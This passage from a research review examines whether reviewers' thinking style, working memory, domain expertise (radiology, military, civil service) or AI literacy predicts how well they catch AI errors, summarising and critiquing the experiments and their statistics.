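Results for need for cognition are inconsistent outside these puzzles. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 computing students 14 programming problems, each with a chatbot's recommendation. Eight recommendations were sound and six contained deliberate faults. Students higher in need for cognition relied on the chatbot more appropriately overall (r = 0.37) and rejected fewer of its sound recommendations (r = −0.31). The researchers found no significant link between need for cognition and accepting the faulty ones.

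The benefit showed up as less underreliance, whereas an employer worried about missed errors would mainly want less overreliance. However, with 50 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link with overreliance. The questionnaire also asked specifically about enjoying programming problems. Students who enjoy programming are often good at it, so the result may reflect skill more than a general love of thinking.

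*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 288 people decided whether to approve eight loan applications, most of them with an AI's prediction and some with an explanation too. Need for cognition had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.78). The odds ratio was 1.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.85 to 1.25, so a large benefit is unlikely. But accuracy combines cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong, and opposite effects on the two could cancel out.

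Cau and Spano suggest that a taste for thinking, or need for cognition, didn't help because the task was too unfamiliar and complicated. Each loan application had eleven attributes, and few participants knew anything about lending. Earlier experiments that found a benefit tended to use simpler tasks, such as choosing ingredients for a low-carbohydrate meal. One of them tested cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they take the AI's advice. If Cau and Spano are right, need for cognition will help least with the difficult cases that organisations most want a person to review.

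Need for cognition didn't predict chatbot use in Yu and colleagues' experiment either. But in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people with a higher need for cognition were somewhat harder for an adviser to persuade.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judged whether an AI's plans and drafts contained errors. Those who scored higher in actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider views and evidence against one's own, were less accurate (odds ratio 0.72). This may be because they also give bad plans the benefit of the doubt, though that is a guess. The result is a reason not to choose reviewers for a thinking style just because it sounds relevant.

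### Working memory and the habit of checking

Someone checking a recommendation has to remember it while comparing it with the evidence. A person with little working memory to spare might give up and accept the recommendation.

An experiment from a psychology laboratory at Clemson University fits this explanation. According to catlab's *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (2016), people did worse when automation recommended the wrong action, and the harm grew as the automation took over more of the decision. The harm was greatest for people with lower working memory, who also trusted the automation more.

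The US Air Force has looked at working memory as a way to choose operators for autonomous systems. In *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) pooled correlations from earlier studies and concluded that cognitive skills such as working memory matter for performance, while the results for personality seemed to depend on circumstances. However, performing well with automation involves more than catching its mistakes, and not every experiment has shown that people with better working memory are less complacent.

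A genetic study shows in more detail what less susceptible people do differently. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) compared two groups of 50 young adults with different variants of a gene that affects dopamine levels in the brain and had been linked to working memory in earlier work. Participants had ten seconds to choose an enemy unit on a map and one of their own units to engage it. An automated aid recommended a pairing, and participants could press a button to see the distances needed to verify it. The aid was right on 160 of 200 trials.

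The two groups were about equally accurate without the aid (83.9 and 82.5 percent) and did equally well when the aid was right. When the aid was wrong, one group was clearly more accurate, by roughly ten points judging from the overall scores. That group also pressed the verification button more often.

Employers should not select reviewers by genotype, and US law forbids it. Small studies of single genes also often fail to replicate, and Parasuraman and colleagues didn't measure anyone's working memory in this study. But the behaviour is informative whatever caused it. The two groups were about equally good at the task itself, and the group that checked more caught more errors without rejecting more correct advice.

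### Better judgement or more checking

A clever reviewer might catch more errors because they are better at recognising a wrong output when they check it, or because they check more often. An employer needs to know which, because it can require people to check outputs but not to be more perceptive.

In the map task, checking more often was enough to improve discernment. The button revealed exact distances, so anyone who read them could see whether the recommendation was right, and people rejected the aid's advice only after seeing evidence against it. If a benefits officer can settle a claim by opening one payslip, requiring them to open it could achieve much of what selecting reviewers for ability would.

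Reviewers need to understand the evidence as well as check it, and fluid intelligence or working memory could plausibly help with this. In Manzey's experiment, eleven people opened every relevant reading and still accepted a false diagnosis. Similarly, an officer might read a payslip but be unable to work out how the overtime rule applies.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with higher fluid intelligence rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers, but the published results don't include how often they rejected right ones. They may have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they may have preferred their own answers whatever the chatbot gave them. The results for the programming students are slightly better evidence of discernment, since those with a higher need for cognition rejected less of the good advice and showed no sign of accepting more of the bad.

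### When the AI is better than every reviewer

In all of these experiments, people had a realistic chance of outperforming the AI. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right half the time, the programming assistant was right on 8 of 14 problems, and the loan model was right on 63 percent of applications. The aid in the military experiment was right 80 percent of the time, slightly less often than participants working without it. Able people could catch errors by doing the task themselves and comparing answers.

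That method works much less well when the AI is better than the reviewer. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 benefits claims, each either granted or refused, and gets 990 right. An officer who decides the same claims alone gets 90 percent right, and the two make their mistakes independently. The officer will disagree with the AI on about 108 claims:

AI right, officer wrong: 990 × 0.10 = 99

AI wrong, officer right: 10 × 0.90 = 9

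If the officer overrules the AI every time they disagree, the officer corrects nine of its ten errors but makes 99 correct decisions wrong. An officer who is right 95 percent of the time would still correct only nine or ten errors while introducing about 50. Both officers would leave fewer errors if they accepted all of the AI's decisions. A strong need for cognition could even be a handicap here, if it makes people attached to answers they have worked out for themselves.

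Ability still helps if the officer treats a disagreement as a reason to investigate rather than a verdict. The first officer's 108 disputed claims contain nine errors, or one in 12, compared with one in 100 among all the claims. The second, more able officer disputes only about 59 claims, and one in six is an error. If a phone call to the claimant's employer can establish the facts, the second officer finds slightly more errors with little more than half the calls.

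This depends on having a check that is more reliable than the officer's own reasoning, and on the officer and the AI making different mistakes. If the same confusing payslips mislead both, the officer will agree with the AI on many of its errors, and those claims will never reach the list.

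## Whether experts in the subject make better reviewers

Organisations usually give review work to people who know the subject, such as radiologists for scans or senior caseworkers for benefits claims, because they assume an expert will notice when the AI is wrong. Experts are also more likely than other reviewers to match the AI's accuracy, and may have information it lacks, such as a patient's history. Researchers have tested the assumption most thoroughly in radiology, and their results support only part of it.

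### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), one of the EDPS's examples, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). They gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious the image looks. Before deciding, they saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested, but there was no such system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

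| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a test using only correct outputs would have shown almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still got over half of the mammograms wrong. These figures don't include unaided reading, so it's unclear how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made without the suggestions.

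Other experiments also suggest that experience helps. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 percent among radiography students and 4.3 percent among qualified radiographers. The radiographers also trusted AI less, so their accuracy may have fallen less because they were more skilled or because they gave the AI less attention.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports the most encouraging result for experts. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

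Small samples make it hard to say how much experience protects reviewers from following wrong AI recommendations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in Milan in which the radiologist Filippo Pesapane and his team secretly moved 30 percent of an AI's mammogram recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw the AI's recommendations first, the least experienced followed 42 percent of the wrong ones and the most experienced followed 30 percent. The difference is about seven cases out of 60, and each group had only two people.

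Forming an opinion first hardly helped the six Milan radiologists. When they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, they followed wrong recommendations 36 percent of the time. When they had already read the mammogram, they changed a correct reading to match the AI's wrong one in 34 percent of cases.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes that inexperienced readers may also have the most to gain when the AI is right, so keeping AI away from junior staff has a drawback. That study of collapsed lungs also found that emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, so experienced doctors can still need the AI's help.

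### Cancers that the software missed

An expert can check an AI's false alarm by looking at the marked spot and finding nothing there, but when the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to check. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error on ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, judged the same cases with a commercial AI product.

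The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71 percent of them (about ten) working alone and 39 percent (between five and six) with the AI. The readers missed cancers with the AI that they could catch without it, which is stronger evidence of overreliance than Dratsch's comparison of right and wrong suggestions.

Readers were more accurate with the AI even on healthy cases that it had wrongly flagged. Among 14 such cases, they correctly cleared 21 percent alone and 39 percent with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone and only two did with the AI.

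The software's scores may explain this. The software marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, and the highest score on that mammogram was 35. A reader who was worried about the area may have found 35 reassuring. The readers may also have become less willing to call anyone back for further tests, which would explain both results. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because the reading with AI always came second.

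Eye tracking showed that readers searched slightly less when the AI had missed a cancer, making 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 when they read unaided. That drop seems too small to explain why they missed so many more cancers. Some may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

These findings don't show that AI makes radiologists worse overall. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports an experiment in which radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and focused more on suspicious areas. In Taib's experiment, the AI was wrong on 28 of 60 cases, far more often than in ordinary screening, so the results show how experienced readers respond to an AI's errors but not how often those errors occur.

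Reviewers who know enough to assess a case correctly may still defer to the AI when deciding what to do about it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists read breast images alongside wrong estimates of cancer risk from a language model. In 19.4 percent of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. They paired a wrong category with the right plan in only 4.3 percent of evaluations. Senior doctors might defer to the AI less often.

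### How radiologists weigh AI against their own reading

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on how experts combine an AI's view with their own. In it, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

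The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. Their estimates did move 18 percent closer to the AI's, and only 16 percent of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate. Seeing the AI's estimates made them more accurate when they were unsure, but less accurate when they were already confident that a disease was absent or when the AI's estimate was uncertain.

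Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. In a simplified form, it is:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

A perfect reasoner would set both b and d to 1 and count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new. The radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight compared with their own view (b was smaller than d), which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

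Suppose that a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks there is a 20 percent chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI's result, taken alone, would multiply the odds by four. The radiologist gives it half weight (b = 0.5), so they double their odds to 1 to 2, or 33 percent. Whether that is too much or too little depends on what the AI has noticed:

| How much of the AI's evidence is new | Correct estimate | Radiologist's estimate | Result |
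|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 50% | 33% | Relies on the AI too little |
| Half of it | 33% | 33% | Correct |
| None, because it saw the same shadow | 20% | 33% | Relies on the AI too much |

The same habit can therefore produce either error. Counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist's decision worse than ignoring the AI, whereas giving the AI too little weight never would, because the radiologist would still move in the right direction but not far enough.

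The software in this experiment dates from 2019, so its accuracy is weak evidence of current systems' accuracy. Radiologists could make the same reasoning errors with newer software, though the mix of errors might change. A better system would probably catch more of what radiologists miss, so those who kept discounting it would make more errors by relying on it too little.

The clinical history, which the AI did not have, made the radiologists more accurate, bringing their estimates about 4 percent closer to the specialists' view. This is a good argument for expert reviewers, but only where they have information that the AI lacks. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless training can correct the reasoning errors, hospitals would do best to give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Few cases would go to a radiologist who could see the AI's estimate, which is the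 arrangement that oversight rules are usually written for.

### Seniority as a way to choose reviewers

Employers may find it hard to pick the experts who use AI well. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of 140 of the radiologists in their data, in which unaided performance did not predict how much the AI helped a radiologist. Neither did years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging or previous use of AI tools, even in combination. The effect still varied from person to person, from a reduction in average error of 1.4 points on a 100-point scale to an increase of 1.3.

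When the analysts used different cases to measure skill and improvement, they found no significant link between how poorly radiologists did alone and how much they gained from AI. When they used the same cases for both, the radiologists who did worst alone seemed to gain the most, but some of them had merely been unlucky the first time and would have improved anyway. Any similar test that uses the same cases for both measurements risks the same error.

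However, the radiologists who were most accurate alone were still generally the most accurate with AI. Measured skill is therefore a sensible basis for hiring reviewers, even though it doesn't predict who will benefit from the system. Years of experience are a poorer basis. More experienced reviewers tended to resist wrong suggestions better in several of the experiments above, but Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed most of the cancers that the AI had missed.

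### Professionals who discount the machine

Experts also reject advice from algorithms when they should take it. In one of the *Algorithm appreciation* experiments, Logg and colleagues compared members of the public with professionals who regularly make forecasts and who, according to NSI's *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), worked in national security. The professionals relied less on an algorithm's advice than the public did, which made them less accurate.

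This doesn't necessarily mean they disliked algorithms. People who forecast for a living may also discount a colleague's advice because they think their own judgement is better. The reviewer rejects correct output either way, but if the cause is self-confidence, telling them more about the algorithm may not help.

Doctors have shown a similar reluctance in real clinical work. DOTmed, a medical trade site, describes a Swedish trial with about 55,000 women in which two radiologists and an AI program each read the mammograms independently. Clinicians then decided whom to call back. They recalled 14.2 percent of the women flagged by only one radiologist, but 4.6 percent of those flagged by only the AI. The AI had identified cancer at a higher rate, which suggests that false alarms don't explain the low recall rate and that the clinicians gave the AI too little weight.

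The British readers relied too much on AI and missed more cancers when the software had found nothing. The Swedish clinicians relied on it too little and were slow to act when only the software had found something. Both responses lead to fewer women being called back, and a hospital could have both problems at once.

### Soldiers and decisions to shoot

*Black Box Warfare* (Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, 2026) reports two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real targeting system. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Critics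 of military AI often expect the opposite tendency, with officers approving whatever targets a system recommends.

This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers always defer to machines. It is weaker evidence about whether they catch errors, because the comparison was between human and machine recommendations, not between right and wrong targets. Suppose soldiers approve 80 percent of a human's recommendations and 70 percent of a machine's. They would be less willing to follow the machine than a colleague, but they could still be approving most of its mistakes.

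The pace of work may matter too. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds a hundred targets in a year with an AI system that generates fifty a day. Someone judging fifty a day may not keep the caution they show in an experiment. He also stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

In another military experiment, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers twelve short films each. In each film a stranger approached friendly troops, and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those of object-recognition software, and these labels could be right or wrong about what was on the screen. The labels had no detectable effect on the trainees' decisions in either direction.

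Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees were confident enough in what they could see to resist a wrong label. The experiment had 81 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. But if this explanation is right, the trainees didn't need much expertise because they felt able to answer the question by looking, such as whether a man was holding a rifle or a camera. Few benefits claims or mammograms are that easy to judge.

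### Civil servants and advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer may rely on AI for some people's cases and not for others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for one form of this, in which people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the group involved. A benefits officer might accept a fraud warning about an immigrant but question the same warning about someone else. The officer's overall rates of overreliance and underreliance could look ordinary even if the errors mostly affected one group.

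*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more when it matches one's prejudices. One experiment, with 904 people, found the effect, but it was no stronger for an algorithm's advice than for a human expert's, so the problem there was people's prejudices rather than their attitude to machines.

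Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, and the pattern did not appear. These officials also did not defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but their experiment can't rule out that civil servants are less prone to selective adherence than the public. The research doesn't show that officials follow stereotyped advice, or that they will stay alert once the scandal fades.

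An organisation can check for the problem by seeding the same errors into cases about different groups and comparing how often reviewers catch them.

### Why expertise can lead to either error

Expertise makes people better at telling right outputs from wrong ones and more confident in their own judgement. Lee and Moray proposed that people hand a task to a machine when they trust it more than themselves. If so, a confident expert will overrule the AI more often than a novice would. This helps only if the expert is confident in the cases where they are right and the AI is wrong.

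Suppose that an AI is right on 90 percent of cases, whether they are easy or hard for people. Two experts each judge 100 cases. Both feel confident about 80 of them and keep their own answer, and both accept the AI's answer on the other 20. They differ only in how often they are right when they feel confident:

first expert: 80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.90 = 94 correct

second expert: 80 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.90 = 82 correct

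The first expert gets more answers right than the AI, which would get 90 right alone. The second gets fewer right than the AI and would do better to accept all of its answers. A manager could not tell the two apart from their confidence or from how often they deferred to the AI. A third expert might be as skilled as the first but too unsure of that skill, and accept all of the AI's answers. That expert would get 90 right, and the organisation would lose the improvement it was paying for.

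Experts' confidence is more likely to be justified when they have evidence of their own, like the clinical history in Agarwal's experiment, or can settle the question by looking at something specific, as with the false aneurysms. It is less reliable when they and the AI are interpreting the same ambiguous image. Experts are most at risk of relying too much on the AI when it reports nothing, because they then have to find the problem without a prompt. They tend to rely on it too little when they disagree with an alarm it raises, or when acting on a wrong recommendation would do visible harm, as with the Israeli soldiers.

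An employer can measure this with a seeded-error test in which reviewers rate how sure they are of each decision. The employer can then compare the reviewers' accuracy on the cases where they felt sure with the AI's accuracy on the same cases. The test should include both things the AI overlooked and false alarms it raised, since the experts who dismissed false aneurysms might not have found real ones that the AI had missed.

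## Whether knowing about AI makes better reviewers

Experts in a subject still miss errors when they and the AI misread the same evidence, so an employer might look instead for people who understand AI itself. Someone who knows that a language model can invent legal citations has a reason to look up the ones it gives, even if they know little law. Researchers call this knowledge AI literacy. Some test it and others ask people how much they know, and the two methods can give opposite results. Very few studies have checked whether people with high AI literacy catch more errors.

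### A curve across nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest relevant experiment. About 1,000 adults in each of nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with some of the aircraft's features hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

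Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining familiarity, experience and knowledge. The table gives their estimates of how often people switched their answer after an algorithm's advice, with other characteristics held constant.

| Measure | What raised the score | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Hearing about AI, following AI news, studying it or working on it | 19% | 29% | 22% |
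| Experience | Programming, and using products while knowing that they contain AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | Right answers to two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | Familiarity and experience count for two-fifths each, knowledge for one-fifth | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn explain the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

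However, switching was not necessarily a mistake. There were only two possible answers and the advice was random, so it contradicted people's first answer about half the time. Switching in 25 percent of rounds therefore means switching in about half of the disagreements, and 16 percent means about a third. Someone who was guessing would gain as often as they lost by switching, so the people the curve shows deferring more may not have made more errors.

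A result in the appendix comes closer to measuring errors. It covers people who did badly in the practice rounds and later switched to the algorithm's answer. The switch was right about half the time for those with the least AI background, no better than chance, and nearly 70 percent of the time for those with the most. This is some evidence that people who know more about AI are more discerning, although they may also have been better educated or more attentive.

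The top end of the curve is also less certain than the rest. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on the combined index. The 16 percent in the bottom row is the published model's prediction for a score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.9, the model predicts roughly 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no AI background. The evidence is fairly good that people with some background defer more than people with none. The evidence that AI experts defer less than people in the middle is weaker, and the data don't show that experts defer less than beginners.

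### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets averaged 0.53 on the AI quiz, and the public averaged 0.27.

The main comparison covers the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 percent, but these percentages also count rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

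Cadets and the public appeared equally likely to reject correct advice, which cadets did in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever made cadets less likely to over-rely on AI did not also make them less likely to under-rely on it.

That would be an important result, but the figures are doubtful. The advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so rejecting correct advice in 45 percent of all rounds would mean rejecting about 90 percent of the correct advice. Kahn and colleagues describe counting only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the person, but their total of 1,592 is close to the number of all easier rounds with an algorithm's advice. 702 people did five easier rounds each, and about 45 percent of those rounds came with an algorithm's advice, which makes roughly 1,580. The cadets' total also matches. The count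 therefore probably includes people who were already right and kept their answer because the algorithm agreed with them. If so, it can't be used to tell whether either group relied on the algorithm too little.

### Whether training explains the difference

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the teaching caused the difference between the groups. They didn't test anyone before and after a course, and the groups differed in several other ways. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless presents the comparison as evidence that training works.

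The cadets had all won places at a selective academy, and the 236 who took part had volunteered from 529 invited. Most were men, and all attended an American institution. The comparison group were members of the public from nine countries, and most were women. They took the survey in 2022, and the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't matter much because recognising aircraft doesn't require knowledge of technology. That is fair for the aircraft task, but they accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores come from everyone's greater exposure to AI since 2022.

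The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is barely better than guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to prefer their own answer to the algorithm's. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

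The same analysis gives a more direct reason to doubt that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. After adjusting for people's group, it found that their AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. If knowledge were responsible, better-informed people within each group should have made fewer errors. But the analysis tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier paper.

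Cadets responded more than the public to how well the adviser had supposedly been tested, which does look like something a good course would teach. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6 percent when it was still being tested. The public switched at almost the same rate either way (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Asking how well a system has been tested is a sensible habit, although in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one.

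The cadets were also more worried than the public that AI is dangerous and less likely to think it is more accurate than people, but they were more excited about it. An employer who selected only applicants with a low opinion of AI might have rejected many of them.

Nobody's life depended on these answers, and the aircraft were only pictures in a survey. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". To find out whether it works, the academy could randomly assign some cadets to take the AI course before the test and others to take it afterwards. (Experiments on short courses come in the section on training.)

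### Why people who know less may be keener on AI

In most of the seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. One might expect the reverse if a little knowledge makes people defer to AI. When Tully and colleagues asked 36 executives at an insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose people who knew more about AI.

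Six of the studies measured AI literacy with a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions. In one, 234 students took the test and then said how far they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from not at all to handing in its work unchanged. Students with lower scores were willing to use it more. In this study and the four that followed, the correlations between test scores and willingness to use AI range from −0.07 to −0.32 (converted from the reported test statistics), so the link is modest at best.

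Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. Suppose an AI system predicts how funny people will find a joke. Someone who knows little about AI may think it must have a sense of humour, and feel awe. Someone who knows more will realise that it can find patterns in how people rated earlier jokes. In a survey of 1,006 Americans, people who scored lower on knowledge of AI agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this sense of magic partly accounted for their greater preference for AI over a human.

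In another survey of 1,000 people, those with lower scores rated AI as less capable and were more afraid of its effects on humanity, so a higher opinion of AI's abilities doesn't explain why they were keener on it. These findings are all correlations, since the researchers didn't teach anyone about AI and test whether it then seemed less magical to them.

The last study tested this explanation by varying the task. People with lower scores were keener on AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, while people with higher scores were keener on it for tasks that don't, such as checking a news outlet's sources. So knowing about AI doesn't make people wary of it for every task. An AI-literate benefits officer might accept the system's arithmetic but be wary of its judgement of whether a claimant sounds honest.

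This helps to predict who will want to use AI, but Tully and colleagues didn't test whether people accepted wrong outputs. How keen someone is to have AI write an essay may not predict whether they will check it.

### Knowing about AI and claiming to know about it

*Personalized to Persuade* seems to contradict Tully. Its 407 British participants considered a fictional city's plan for flood barriers, and experts recommended setting money aside for the risks. Participants approved or rejected the budget, talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts were exaggerating, and decided again. More than half of those who had first approved the budget then rejected it.

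People who rated their own AI literacy higher were more likely to follow the assistant. If someone had a 56 percent chance of switching from approval to rejection, a self-rating one standard deviation higher would raise that chance to roughly 65 percent. Yet these people also rated the assistant less competent. *Personalized to Persuade* notes that their self-ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge. Participants only rated how familiar they were with seven AI-related items, and nobody tested whether they understood them.

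That is a plausible way to reconcile the two results, because self-ratings and tests measure largely different things. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which presents a new test, cites research showing that people's ratings of their own AI literacy have little or no correlation with what they know. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a mismatch between self-ratings and knowledge. If the correlation were 0.2 and an employer hired the half of applicants who rated themselves highest, about 56 percent of those hired would score in the top half on a test, compared with 50 percent if the employer hired at random.

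The nine-country experiment offers some indirect support. Switching rose most with self-reported familiarity, from 19 to 29 percent, and least with quiz scores, from 22 to 25 percent. Feeling familiar with AI may encourage people to defer to it more than actual knowledge does.

But no experiment here tested people's knowledge of AI, had the same people rate their own knowledge, and then checked how often they accepted wrong outputs, so the explanation remains a guess. Tully also mostly asked whether people would use AI, while the flood experiment measured whether they changed a decision after hearing an AI assistant's arguments. That decision had no right answer, so following the assistant wasn't necessarily overreliance. Some participants may have found its arguments good without thinking highly of the assistant.

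In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students used a language model for a science task. Their ratings of their own knowledge and skills also did not predict how they managed their use of the model or how well they did.

Another problem is that some questionnaires combine unrelated things into one score. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) used eight statements and questions covering skill with AI products, ethical behaviour, alertness to misuse, how often people use chatbots and how well they know the limitations. An applicant could score well by using a chatbot every day and claiming to behave ethically, even if they knew little about when it makes mistakes.

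### People who know about AI and misjudge their own work

A reviewer who overestimates how well they and the AI are doing may see little reason to check its answers. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. They did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done, despite being promised extra pay for accurate estimates. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their performance less accurately. A second experiment, with 452 people, had similar results.

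Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. That seems plausible, since a user can know how a model was trained without knowing whether a particular answer is right. People who know about AI may also have expected a high score because they had heard how well it does on such exams.

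If so, they were wrong partly because the model they used was weaker than current ones, which would solve nearly all of these problems. People with the same confidence might now be about right, though they could still be wrong about tasks on which AI does worse. The experiment doesn't show whether the more literate participants accepted more wrong answers, only that they were worse at estimating how many they had got right.

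### How often someone uses AI

Regular use of AI doesn't necessarily mean that an applicant understands it, though employers might assume it does. Two people could use a chatbot every day, one pasting its answers into emails and the other checking every figure, and both would give the same answer when asked how often they use it.

In the flood experiment, frequent chatbot users trusted the assistant more but were not significantly more likely to follow it. People who rated their AI literacy higher trusted the assistant's competence less but relied on it more. An employer who combined frequency of use and self-rated literacy into one score might find that it predicted neither trust nor reliance. In Colombatto and colleagues' event-planning experiment, frequency of use was only weakly linked to reliance.

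Which tools people use also matters. In one study, Tully and colleagues asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI product in the previous six months, and averaged the answers. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the data and separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four kinds, which included image generators and health apps.

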